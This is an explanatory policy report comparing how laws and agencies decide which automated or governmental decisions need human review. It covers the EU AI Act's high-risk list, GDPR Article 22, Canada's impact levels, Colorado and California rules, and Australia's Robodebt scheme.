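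Agencies have reasons to keep a rule below the $100 million threshold. Under a 2025 order, an agency that issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) applies this requirement only to significant regulations that impose costs. A rule that isn't classed as significant avoids both the review and the repeal requirement. In *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013), the legal scholar Jennifer Nou explains how agencies can shield their work from the White House, for instance by dividing up a rule or issuing informal guidance instead. She argues that agencies have the means and motive to do this, but there is little evidence of how often they deliberately keep a rule under $100 million. Companies and banks, however, are known to avoid the thresholds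 that apply to them.

The White House has a partial defence, because a rule can count as "significant" for reasons other than its cost. OIRA, its regulatory review office, can review a low-cost rule if it would materially harm part of the economy or raises new legal or policy issues. Agencies send OIRA lists of planned rules and say which they consider significant, and OIRA can disagree.

### Numbers and words compared

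The numerical tests are predictable. A commander with a cut-off of 10 knows that a strike predicted to kill 12 civilians needs approval, whereas the EPA's lawyers could only guess whether the justices would find its power-plant rule major. But the result depends on how accurate the prediction is, and the people who make the prediction often want to go ahead. If planners count only half the people in a building, a strike that will kill 40 is predicted to kill 20, and doesn't need approval under a cut-off of 30. OIRA can at least challenge an agency's figures from outside.

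Numerical thresholds are also easier to evade by splitting a large action into smaller ones, at least when they apply to one action at a time. Ten strikes predicted to kill 29 people each would together kill 290, but none would reach a cut-off of 30. The courts avoided this problem in the tariff and police cases by judging everything the government could do with the power it claimed. They could do so because no rule limited them to a fixed unit, such as a single action, but the same freedom lets judges disagree about what is major or essential.

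Combining a numerical threshold with a verbal test, as the White House does, covers some of the weaknesses of each. But a person has to apply the verbal test to every case below the threshold. That is manageable for a few thousand federal rules a year, but not for the benefits agency's million decisions.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All four tests move a decision from one group of people to another. A commander who has doubts about a planned strike below the cut-off can still call a superior. Software handling a decision below a consequence threshold proceeds unless its designers gave it a way to stop and refer the case to a person, so a threshold set too high can do more damage when software decides the cases under it than when people do.

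The reasons for moving the decision also differ. Judges send major questions to Congress because voters elect it, even though the EPA knows more about power stations. A caseworker who takes over from the benefits agency's software isn't elected, so requiring a human decision there needs another justification, such as catching errors. The court doctrines are therefore weak evidence that a person would decide better than a machine.

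Higher authorities also handle far fewer cases than AI systems do. Hesse's parliament could never have approved 14,000 police searches a year, and the Constitutional Court required it only to set the limits once, in a statute. Until it did, the court let the police continue searches to prevent future offences only under strict conditions, including a written justification for each search.

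## How does the EU AI Act draw its high-risk line?

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices and puts extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, but few or none on most other AI. The US military and the White House sorted decisions by the size of their likely effects, but the Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, a system is high-risk if its use appears on a list.

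### Classifying a recruitment tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters the five best matches. The Act calls the company the "provider" and the employers who use the tool "deployers". The provider has to classify the tool before putting it on the market.

The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that some automated decision-making systems don't meet this definition. Programs that only follow rules written by people generally don't, so a benefits agency could use a simple income formula to stop a million payments without coming under the Act. The recruitment tool learned its scoring from past hiring decisions,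 so the Act covers it.

The provider then checks the list of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. If the tool guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews, the provider couldn't sell it, because the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace. A tool that only reads CVs passes this step.

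Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo third-party assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. Those laws cover goods such as medical devices, lifts and toys, so AI that guides a surgical robot can qualify. CV software isn't part of any such product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

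Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if Annex III lists its use. The annex groups uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has its own list of specific uses, so operating in one of these areas does not automatically make a system high-risk. The employment list includes AI for recruitment, in particular for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The tool filters applications and evaluates candidates, so its use is on the list.

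The provider's last hope is the exemption in Article 6(3), for listed systems that pose no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. That sounds like a test of size, but the provider has to show that the system does one of four limited kinds of work:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews.
- It improves something a person has already finished, for example by polishing a recruiter's letter.
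- It looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them, as in an audit of old hiring records for bias.
- It prepares material for someone else's assessment, for example by translating applications.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm commentary, advises reading all four narrowly. The recruitment tool does none of them, because it influences which applicants a recruiter considers.

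A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot use the exemption. Profiling, as defined in EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work. The European Commission applies this rule to software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels each applicant low, medium or high risk.

A provider can't avoid high-risk status by adding a person. In one of the European Commission's examples, recruiters can override a tool's ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Splitting the tool into modules wouldn't avoid high-risk status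 either, because the draft guidelines call for assessing the modules together.

So whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot marketed for almost any purpose is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, such as ranking CVs. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. An employer who turns a chatbot sold for other purposes into a CV ranker can take on the provider's duties.

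Providers classify their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasons, register the system in an EU database and give its assessment to national authorities if they ask.

### Forty applicants or four million

The Act puts a hiring tool in the same risk tier whether a café uses it on 40 applicants or a recruitment platform uses it on 4 million. If the tool wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, the café will probably reject nobody by mistake, while the platform will wrongly reject 40,000 people.

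Article 6 contains no amounts of money either. The credit entry in Annex III covers only natural persons, so software used to assess one person for €500 of credit is high-risk, while software used to assess a manufacturer with 2,000 employees for a €50 million loan is not. The European Commission confirms in its draft that a loan to a company falls outside the entry even when the company's owner backs it personally.

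The Act classifies each AI system as a whole, so the system's large and small decisions get the same treatment. If a benefits agency used AI to adjust payments, the AI would be high-risk whether it cut a household's payment by €5 or ended it.

Size matters elsewhere in the Act. Smaller providers can file simpler documentation, and any provider may scale its quality management to its size if it keeps the required level of protection. But a company's size doesn't determine how many people its AI affects, since a ten-person start-up can sell a tool that screens millions. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU justifies this supervision partly by the platforms' reach, but the change affects only who enforces the rules. A separate chapter uses training computation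 to set duties for developers of general-purpose models.

### How impact dropped out of the test

The Commission's first plan gave impact a larger role. Its White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, suggested that an AI application should normally be high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also likely to create them. A hospital's appointment scheduler would meet the first condition but usually fail the second. To judge the use, the Commission proposed looking at its impact on people, including legal effects, injury, death and effects they could not reasonably avoid. The Commission already wanted to make an exception for recruitment and treat it as high-risk in every sector.

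The Commission's formal proposal of April 2021 replaced this test with a list of uses, Annex III. Every use on the list counted as high-risk, with no exemption, so nobody would have to assess each application's impact.

In 2023, the European Parliament tried to make size part of the test again. Under its proposal, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, judged by factors such as severity, probability, duration and whether it could affect many people. Parliament also wanted to list the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, which would have added a user count to Annex III. Negotiators dropped both changes. The final text has an exemption, but it depends on the system's task.

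The measures of impact remain in Article 7, which governs changes to the list. The Commission can add a use within the eight areas if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It must consider how widely people use the AI, how severe the harm could be and whether it could affect many people or one group disproportionately. It must also consider how far people depend on the outcome, for instance because they can't reasonably opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse it. Article 7 gives no numbers or weights for these criteria.

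The reversibility criterion in Article 7 can't distinguish a mistake that takes a day to repair from a permanent one. Only harms to health, safety or fundamental rights can put a use on the high-risk list, and under Article 7 an outcome that causes any of those harms never counts as easily reversible.

### What high-risk status requires of people

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and meet requirements for accuracy and security. Article 14 also requires them to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

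None of this requires a person to make or even see each decision. An employer could let the tool reject 3,900 of 4,000 applicants by itself while a trained employee monitors the results and can step in. This is human-on-the-loop rather than human-in-the-loop oversight. Article 14 can allow it, although Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may still restrict it.

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. An authority could therefore expect more supervision at the platform with 4 million applicants than at the café. But someone has to interpret this standard, and it doesn't specify a size at which a person must make the decision.

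The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away.

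If two checkers each miss 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). The true figure would probably be higher, because both see the same poor image and may be misled by the same resemblance.

The two-person rule applies to every match, even when the resulting action is minor. It doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner's face. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

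### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. An EU amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The amendment left Articles 7 and 14 and Annex III unchanged.

The EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. If a provider follows the official standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one standard, on quality management, was out.

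Many existing systems will have longer to comply. A recruitment tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. One sale before then is enough to exempt later copies of the same model, including those sold to other employers. Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

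The guidelines are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May and does not appear to have adopted a final version as of early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could disagree with the Commission's view of human involvement or with any of its examples.

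### Arguments for and against a list

A list lets a provider classify its tool before the first sale, when it can't know how many people its customers will assess. With a threshold of 100,000 applicants, the tool could become high-risk when one more employer signed up, long after it was designed. A list also keeps the provider from avoiding the high-risk label by arguing that its customers are small or that its tool rarely makes mistakes.

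The exemption makes the list less predictable, and the draft guidelines on Annex III are nearly 150 pages long. In the European Commission's examples, software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search is exempt, while software that searches CVs by recruiters' criteria and produces a shortlist is high-risk. A developer might make exempt software high-risk by adding a button that sorts the search results by relevance.

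Critics can also object that the list covers trivial uses. The café with 40 applicants is one example. Another comes from the European Commission, which treats a law firm's software as high-risk because it assigns work to lawyers based on factors such as how quickly they answer emails. The Commission argues that these assignments shape long-term careers. It makes a similar argument about a platform that ranks self-employed people for customers who need help with various tasks, because a low ranking can lose someone future work as well as the current job. That is a good reason to assess the system as a whole, but a weaker reason to treat a café's single use of the tool as high-risk.

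Annex III omits some much larger uses. It covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. Its credit entry excludes fraud detection, although a faulty fraud detector could lock thousands of customers out of their accounts overnight. Social media recommender systems, which choose what hundreds of millions of people see, have no general entry. The Commission could probably add car insurance under essential services, but adding a use outside the annex's eight areas would require new legislation.

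For a consequence threshold, these omissions are worse than the trivial entries. A needless entry creates expense and paperwork for a provider and may keep a useful tool off the market, but if an entry is missing, Article 14 doesn't require the provider to make the system overseeable, however many people it affects. Even with a listed system, an employer still has to decide which cases need a human decision. The café might let the tool rank everyone, since its owner can read all 40 CVs anyway. The platform would need a further rule, such as requiring a recruiter to decide before the tool excludes an applicant from every vacancy.

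## How do other laws pick out the automated decisions that need a person?

The EU AI Act classifies whole systems, so it doesn't settle which of a recruitment platform's 4 million applicants a person must consider. Laws on automated decisions come closer to a consequence threshold, because most of them depend on what a decision does to one individual. They usually test both how much the decision matters to that individual and how much the software contributed to it.

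The second test has little to do with consequences, since an applicant who can't get a mortgage loses the house whether a computer or a banker refused it. Legislators include the test because a banker who really considers the application has already given the applicant the human decision that the law would otherwise require. But an organisation may also try to use the test to avoid the rule, as when a bank places an employee between the software and the applicant. The laws differ a great deal in how easily that works.

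### Article 22 of the GDPR

A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour. An EU directive extended this principle beyond the courts in 1995, and since 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, breaks Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly".

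A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contracts, for example by refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Neither mentions an amount of money or a number of people, so this part of Article 22 is a standard that someone has to interpret.

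Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless the human involvement is meaningful. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody objects. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this.

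The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires a human to make some decisions, but for others it gives people only a right to later review.

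The EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and banks use the scores to decide on loans. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bureau can therefore come under the article even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

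The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a bank's refusal rate can't be used to set one. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, its staff might be following the score, or they might be reading each file and finding the same unpaid debts that lowered it. Telling a real review from a nominal one is a separate, difficult problem.

The result also depends on which decision someone examines. Suppose an employer's software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and hires one person. The recruiter decided whom to hire, but if each rejection counts as a separate decision, the software made 950 of them alone.

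### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about how it used automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The case covers events between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

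The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, few for a company of Uber's size. Article 22 would have protected even a single driver, because its test is how badly a decision affects each person, and these drivers lost their income from the platform. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the authority has not published the number of drivers affected.

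The GDPR lists the number of people affected among the factors a regulator considers when setting a fine. But the maximum fine is 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the authority could have fined it up to about €1.78 billion, and it imposed 46% of that.

Temporary deactivations counted as well as permanent ones. A driver locked out for a week lost a week's income from the app, even though Uber could reopen the account in seconds. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. An appeal afterwards would not have been enough.

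The fine shows how one regulator applies Article 22. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, so the courts may still reduce or cancel the fine.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The rules still apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the absence of "meaningful human involvement" is now written into the law. The main change, as Rijo explains, is that organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone if they provide safeguards, except where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention.

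A UK delivery company could therefore let software suspend a courier today and offer a human review next week, provided it followed the rest of data protection law. A courier who normally earns £80 a day and is wrongly suspended for ten days loses £800, which the review itself doesn't repay.

The new approach saves a lot of work. Suppose the benefits agency's 1,000,000 yearly decisions all counted as significant, and 20,000 of them were wrong. A strict ban on automated decisions would require a person to consider all 1,000,000. Under a right to later review, caseworkers would review only 14,000 files if a fifth of the wrongly treated claimants appealed along with 10,000 others. But 16,000 wrong decisions would stand even if the caseworkers made no mistakes. Claimants who don't understand the letter or are too ill to reply are among the least likely to appeal.

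### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government measures the importance of automated decisions in points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal institutions but not private companies. It covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgment, so keeping an official involved doesn't exempt a system. How much human involvement the directive requires depends on the system's impact level, from I to IV.

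The directive describes the levels partly by reversibility, from Level I decisions, whose effects are often reversible and brief, to Level IV decisions, whose effects are often irreversible and perpetual. The April 2023 text lets software decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II but requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department's most senior official must also approve a Level III system before it goes into use, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

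Departments find the level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points in total. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the effects of the decision up to 52. The other 62 points are for questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

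Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department does to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. If the department gets at least 80% of these mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level:

- Level I: 0% to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
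- Level IV: 76% to 100%

Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a disability benefit, and the system gets 95 of 169 risk points, or 56%. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also has at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, which meets the 80% threshold, the risk score is cut by 15% to 80.75, or 48%. The system is then at Level II, and the software may decide alone.

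The discount makes this difference for any system with a risk score from 86 to 99. There is a reasonable case for it, because better data should lead to fewer wrong decisions and an audit trail helps staff find the ones that remain. But neither makes a wrongful refusal less severe for the claimant. Better data and an audit trail could therefore count for something under a threshold based on expected harm, but they would not affect one based on severity.

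As with other combined scores, Canada's total also lets low scores in some areas offset grave effects. A system with the maximum 52 points for effects and 8 for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%. It would be Level II unless it scored about 26 more points elsewhere. Most systems with such grave effects probably would, since they tend to use a lot of personal data. A simple program that needs little data might not, but a separate threshold for effects would catch it.

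Not knowing the answer to a question also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option in that case. A department that has never studied how a wrong refusal affects claimants could therefore get a lower level than one that has studied it and found serious harm. Departments must publish the results, though, so outsiders can challenge them.

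The number of decisions matters less. Assessors consider effects on communities as well as individuals, and the tool suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles high volumes or affects many clients. But the level changes only when the department completes a new assessment. If a system grows from 10,000 cases a year to 1,000,000, that growth alone doesn't trigger a requirement for a human decision-maker.

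### Significant and consequential decisions in the United States

California and Colorado judge importance mainly by the area of life that a decision affects. California regulates "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "consequential decisions" in the same areas and in insurance, public benefits and essential government services.

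Colorado's definition also includes prices and other terms, but only if they are likely to materially limit someone's access. A premium $5 higher than a neighbour's probably wouldn't qualify, while one that makes insurance unaffordable would. The law leaves out low-stakes and routine decisions, along with advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention.

These exclusions can matter more than the size of the harm. Colorado's law covers employment only where the work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Deactivations like Uber's could fall outside the law if the drivers were independent contractors, even though they would lose as much as drivers in France. The fraud exclusion might remove some deactivations even if the drivers were employees.

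The two states differ more sharply on how much the software must contribute to a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only if software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

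In Colorado, the software only has to "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, calls this a significantly lower threshold than California's and warns that it could disrupt routine business.

Colorado's attorney general made the threshold easier to reach in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Under the presumption quoted in Staney (2026), *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it ranked, scored or classified a person and the employer looked at the result before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence, for instance that the person who decided had enough time and independently reviewed substantial other information.

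The rules include the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. In California, the manager's involvement would probably mean the rules don't cover the tool. In Colorado, the presumption applies because the manager saw the score, though the employer can probably rebut it by documenting the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the tool is covered in Colorado and almost certainly in California too.

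In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that Colorado should narrow the presumption to match the statute. The objection has some force, because the statute requires the output to affect the outcome, and a score that a manager sees but ignores doesn't affect it. But a rejected applicant can't know what the manager did with the score, whereas the employer can keep a record. Managers may also find it hard to judge how much a score influenced them.

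Neither California nor Colorado requires a covered decision to go to a person first. Zweifel-Keegan reports that a California business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Some hiring and admissions tools that assess ability without unlawful discrimination are exempt from both duties. Colorado lets people request a human review after an adverse outcome, but requires one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the new rules, the employer must finish the review within 45 days, and AI may not assist in it.

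Colorado's law thus covers more decisions than Article 22 but imposes weaker requirements on them. That is a sensible trade if reviewers are scarce. A ban on every decision that software influences would stop most large employers from using ranking tools, while a notice and an optional review cost much less per case.

California's rules also depend on the size of the business, whereas Colorado's have no minimum size. California's apply only to companies that meet at least one of three conditions: having more than about $28 million in annual revenue, processing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earning over half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The 100,000 threshold is a rare headcount in this area of law, but it counts the people in a company's records, not those its software harms. A small lender with 20,000 customers could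 let software refuse loans without coming under the rules.

### What Colorado can enforce

Neither state's rules apply yet. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has paused enforcement in Colorado.

The pause comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's earlier AI law, from 2024. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes an order of 27 April that bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order gives xAI 28 days to make that request after the state adopts final rules under the 2024 law or any replacement. Colorado has since replaced the 2024 law with Senate Bill 26-189.

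Staney says enforcement of the new law is on hold. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state can't later penalise violations during the pause. Since only the attorney general can enforce the law, an employer that ignores it in January would, as things stand, face no penalty under it.

Even after the pause, the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and that nobody has defined the phrase. So the presumption about scores may have little effect for some time, except on employers that choose to comply early.

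### Singapore's matrix

The second edition of Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2020, starts with the potential harm to the individual rather than how much the software contributed to a decision. A company rates the probability and the severity of that harm each as low or high, then decides how much human involvement is appropriate.

The company can put a human in the loop, let the software run alone, or have someone supervise it and take over when needed. Singapore's framework calls the last arrangement "human-over-the-loop", which is close to what others call "on the loop". In one of its examples, an online shop can leave a human out of product recommendations because a bad one does little harm when the customer still chooses what to buy. Under the framework, companies should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could realistically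 step in.

This order of reasoning is the closest here to a consequence threshold, because the likely harm determines the software's role. The matrix also distinguishes between risks with the same expected loss. A 1-in-2 chance of losing €20 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing €100,000 both have an expected loss of €10, but the company would classify the first as high probability and low severity, and the second as low probability and high severity.

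But Singapore doesn't define where "low" ends and "high" begins, and each company rates its own software. Looking at one individual at a time can also make a common harm seem rare. If each decision had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a €100,000 loss, a system that made 1,000,000 decisions a year would cause about 100 such losses annually. Singapore has since written a separate framework for AI agents, which can take many actions on one instruction.

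### The rules compared

None of these rules requires a human decision on the grounds that many small effects add up to a large total. Several use numbers for other purposes, such as setting a fine or exempting small businesses.

| Rule | Unit | Measure | Trigger | Result | Does it count totals across decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | One decision, or a score that someone draws strongly on | Effect on the individual | Legal or similarly significant effect, with no meaningful human involvement | Ban on deciding by software alone; human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | No, though the number of people affected can influence the fine |
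| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | One decision | Effect on the individual | Much the same as in the GDPR | Software may decide, with a right to contest and to human intervention; stricter limits for sensitive data | No |
| Canada's directive | One system | Points for risk, less a discount for mitigation | Level III or IV, meaning a score of 51% or more | A human makes the final decision | No, though high volumes may prompt more frequent reviews |
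| California's rules (from January 2027) | One decision by a business above a minimum size | Area of life affected, and whether the business provides or denies something | Software replaces or substantially replaces the human decision | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | No, though a count of 100,000 consumers or households can bring a business under the rules |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 (from January 2027, enforcement paused) | One decision | Area of life affected, and effect on access | Software materially influences the decision | Notice, then human review on request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | No |
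| Singapore's 2020 framework (voluntary) | One type of decision | Probability and severity of harm to an individual | The company's own rating of low or high | The company chooses a human in, over or out of the loop | No |

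## What happened in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Most of the rules in the table are too new for anyone to know what they prevent, but two older scandals can serve as a test. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people who had received benefits. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefit. Official inquiries have established who made the decisions in both cases and what they knew.

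### How Robodebt turned earnings into debts

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the two records by computer and asked recipients to explain any difference online. If someone gave no acceptable explanation, the software used income averaging, which meant dividing the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treating the result as the person's earnings for each one.

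Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, or A$20,800 in total, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no income. Averaging the total over all 26 fortnights gives A$800 in each, so the person seems to have hidden A$800 of income every fortnight while on benefits.

Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (A$800 − A$100) = A$350 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$4,550, which a 10% penalty raises to A$5,005, even though the person owes nothing.

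Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount in every fortnight of the period. An expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, described in Austaxpolicy, found such steady earnings unlikely for the many recipients who don't work standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Even a truthful reply could produce a debt. The department's first letter asked people to confirm the employer's figure, and some did so because it was their correct income for the year. Nobody warned them that the software would then average it.

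### The check that the department removed

The department had compared these records for years, but a difference used to be only a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department might claim a debt only after this process.

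Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt. They had to do this for periods up to about five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since gone out of business. The department also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people reply online.

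Many people never replied. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would depend on averaging. By late January 2017 it had used averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

By then the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had once reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

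### Legal warnings and the Royal Commission

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law, which required the department to look at actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. But Cabinet approved a proposal that didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

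Members of an appeals tribunal later cancelled some debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department corrected the debts of people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily use them.

In August 2018 a law firm also concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the government never asked for a final version. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that averages couldn't prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings.

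The departments also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The Royal Commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes this as thwarting one of the best chances to end the scheme. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics.

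In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it by early 2017. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, explaining in plain language how the process works, and giving independent experts access to the underlying rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider having a body audit these systems. None of its recommendations requires a person to make decisions above a certain size.

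### What Robodebt cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest.

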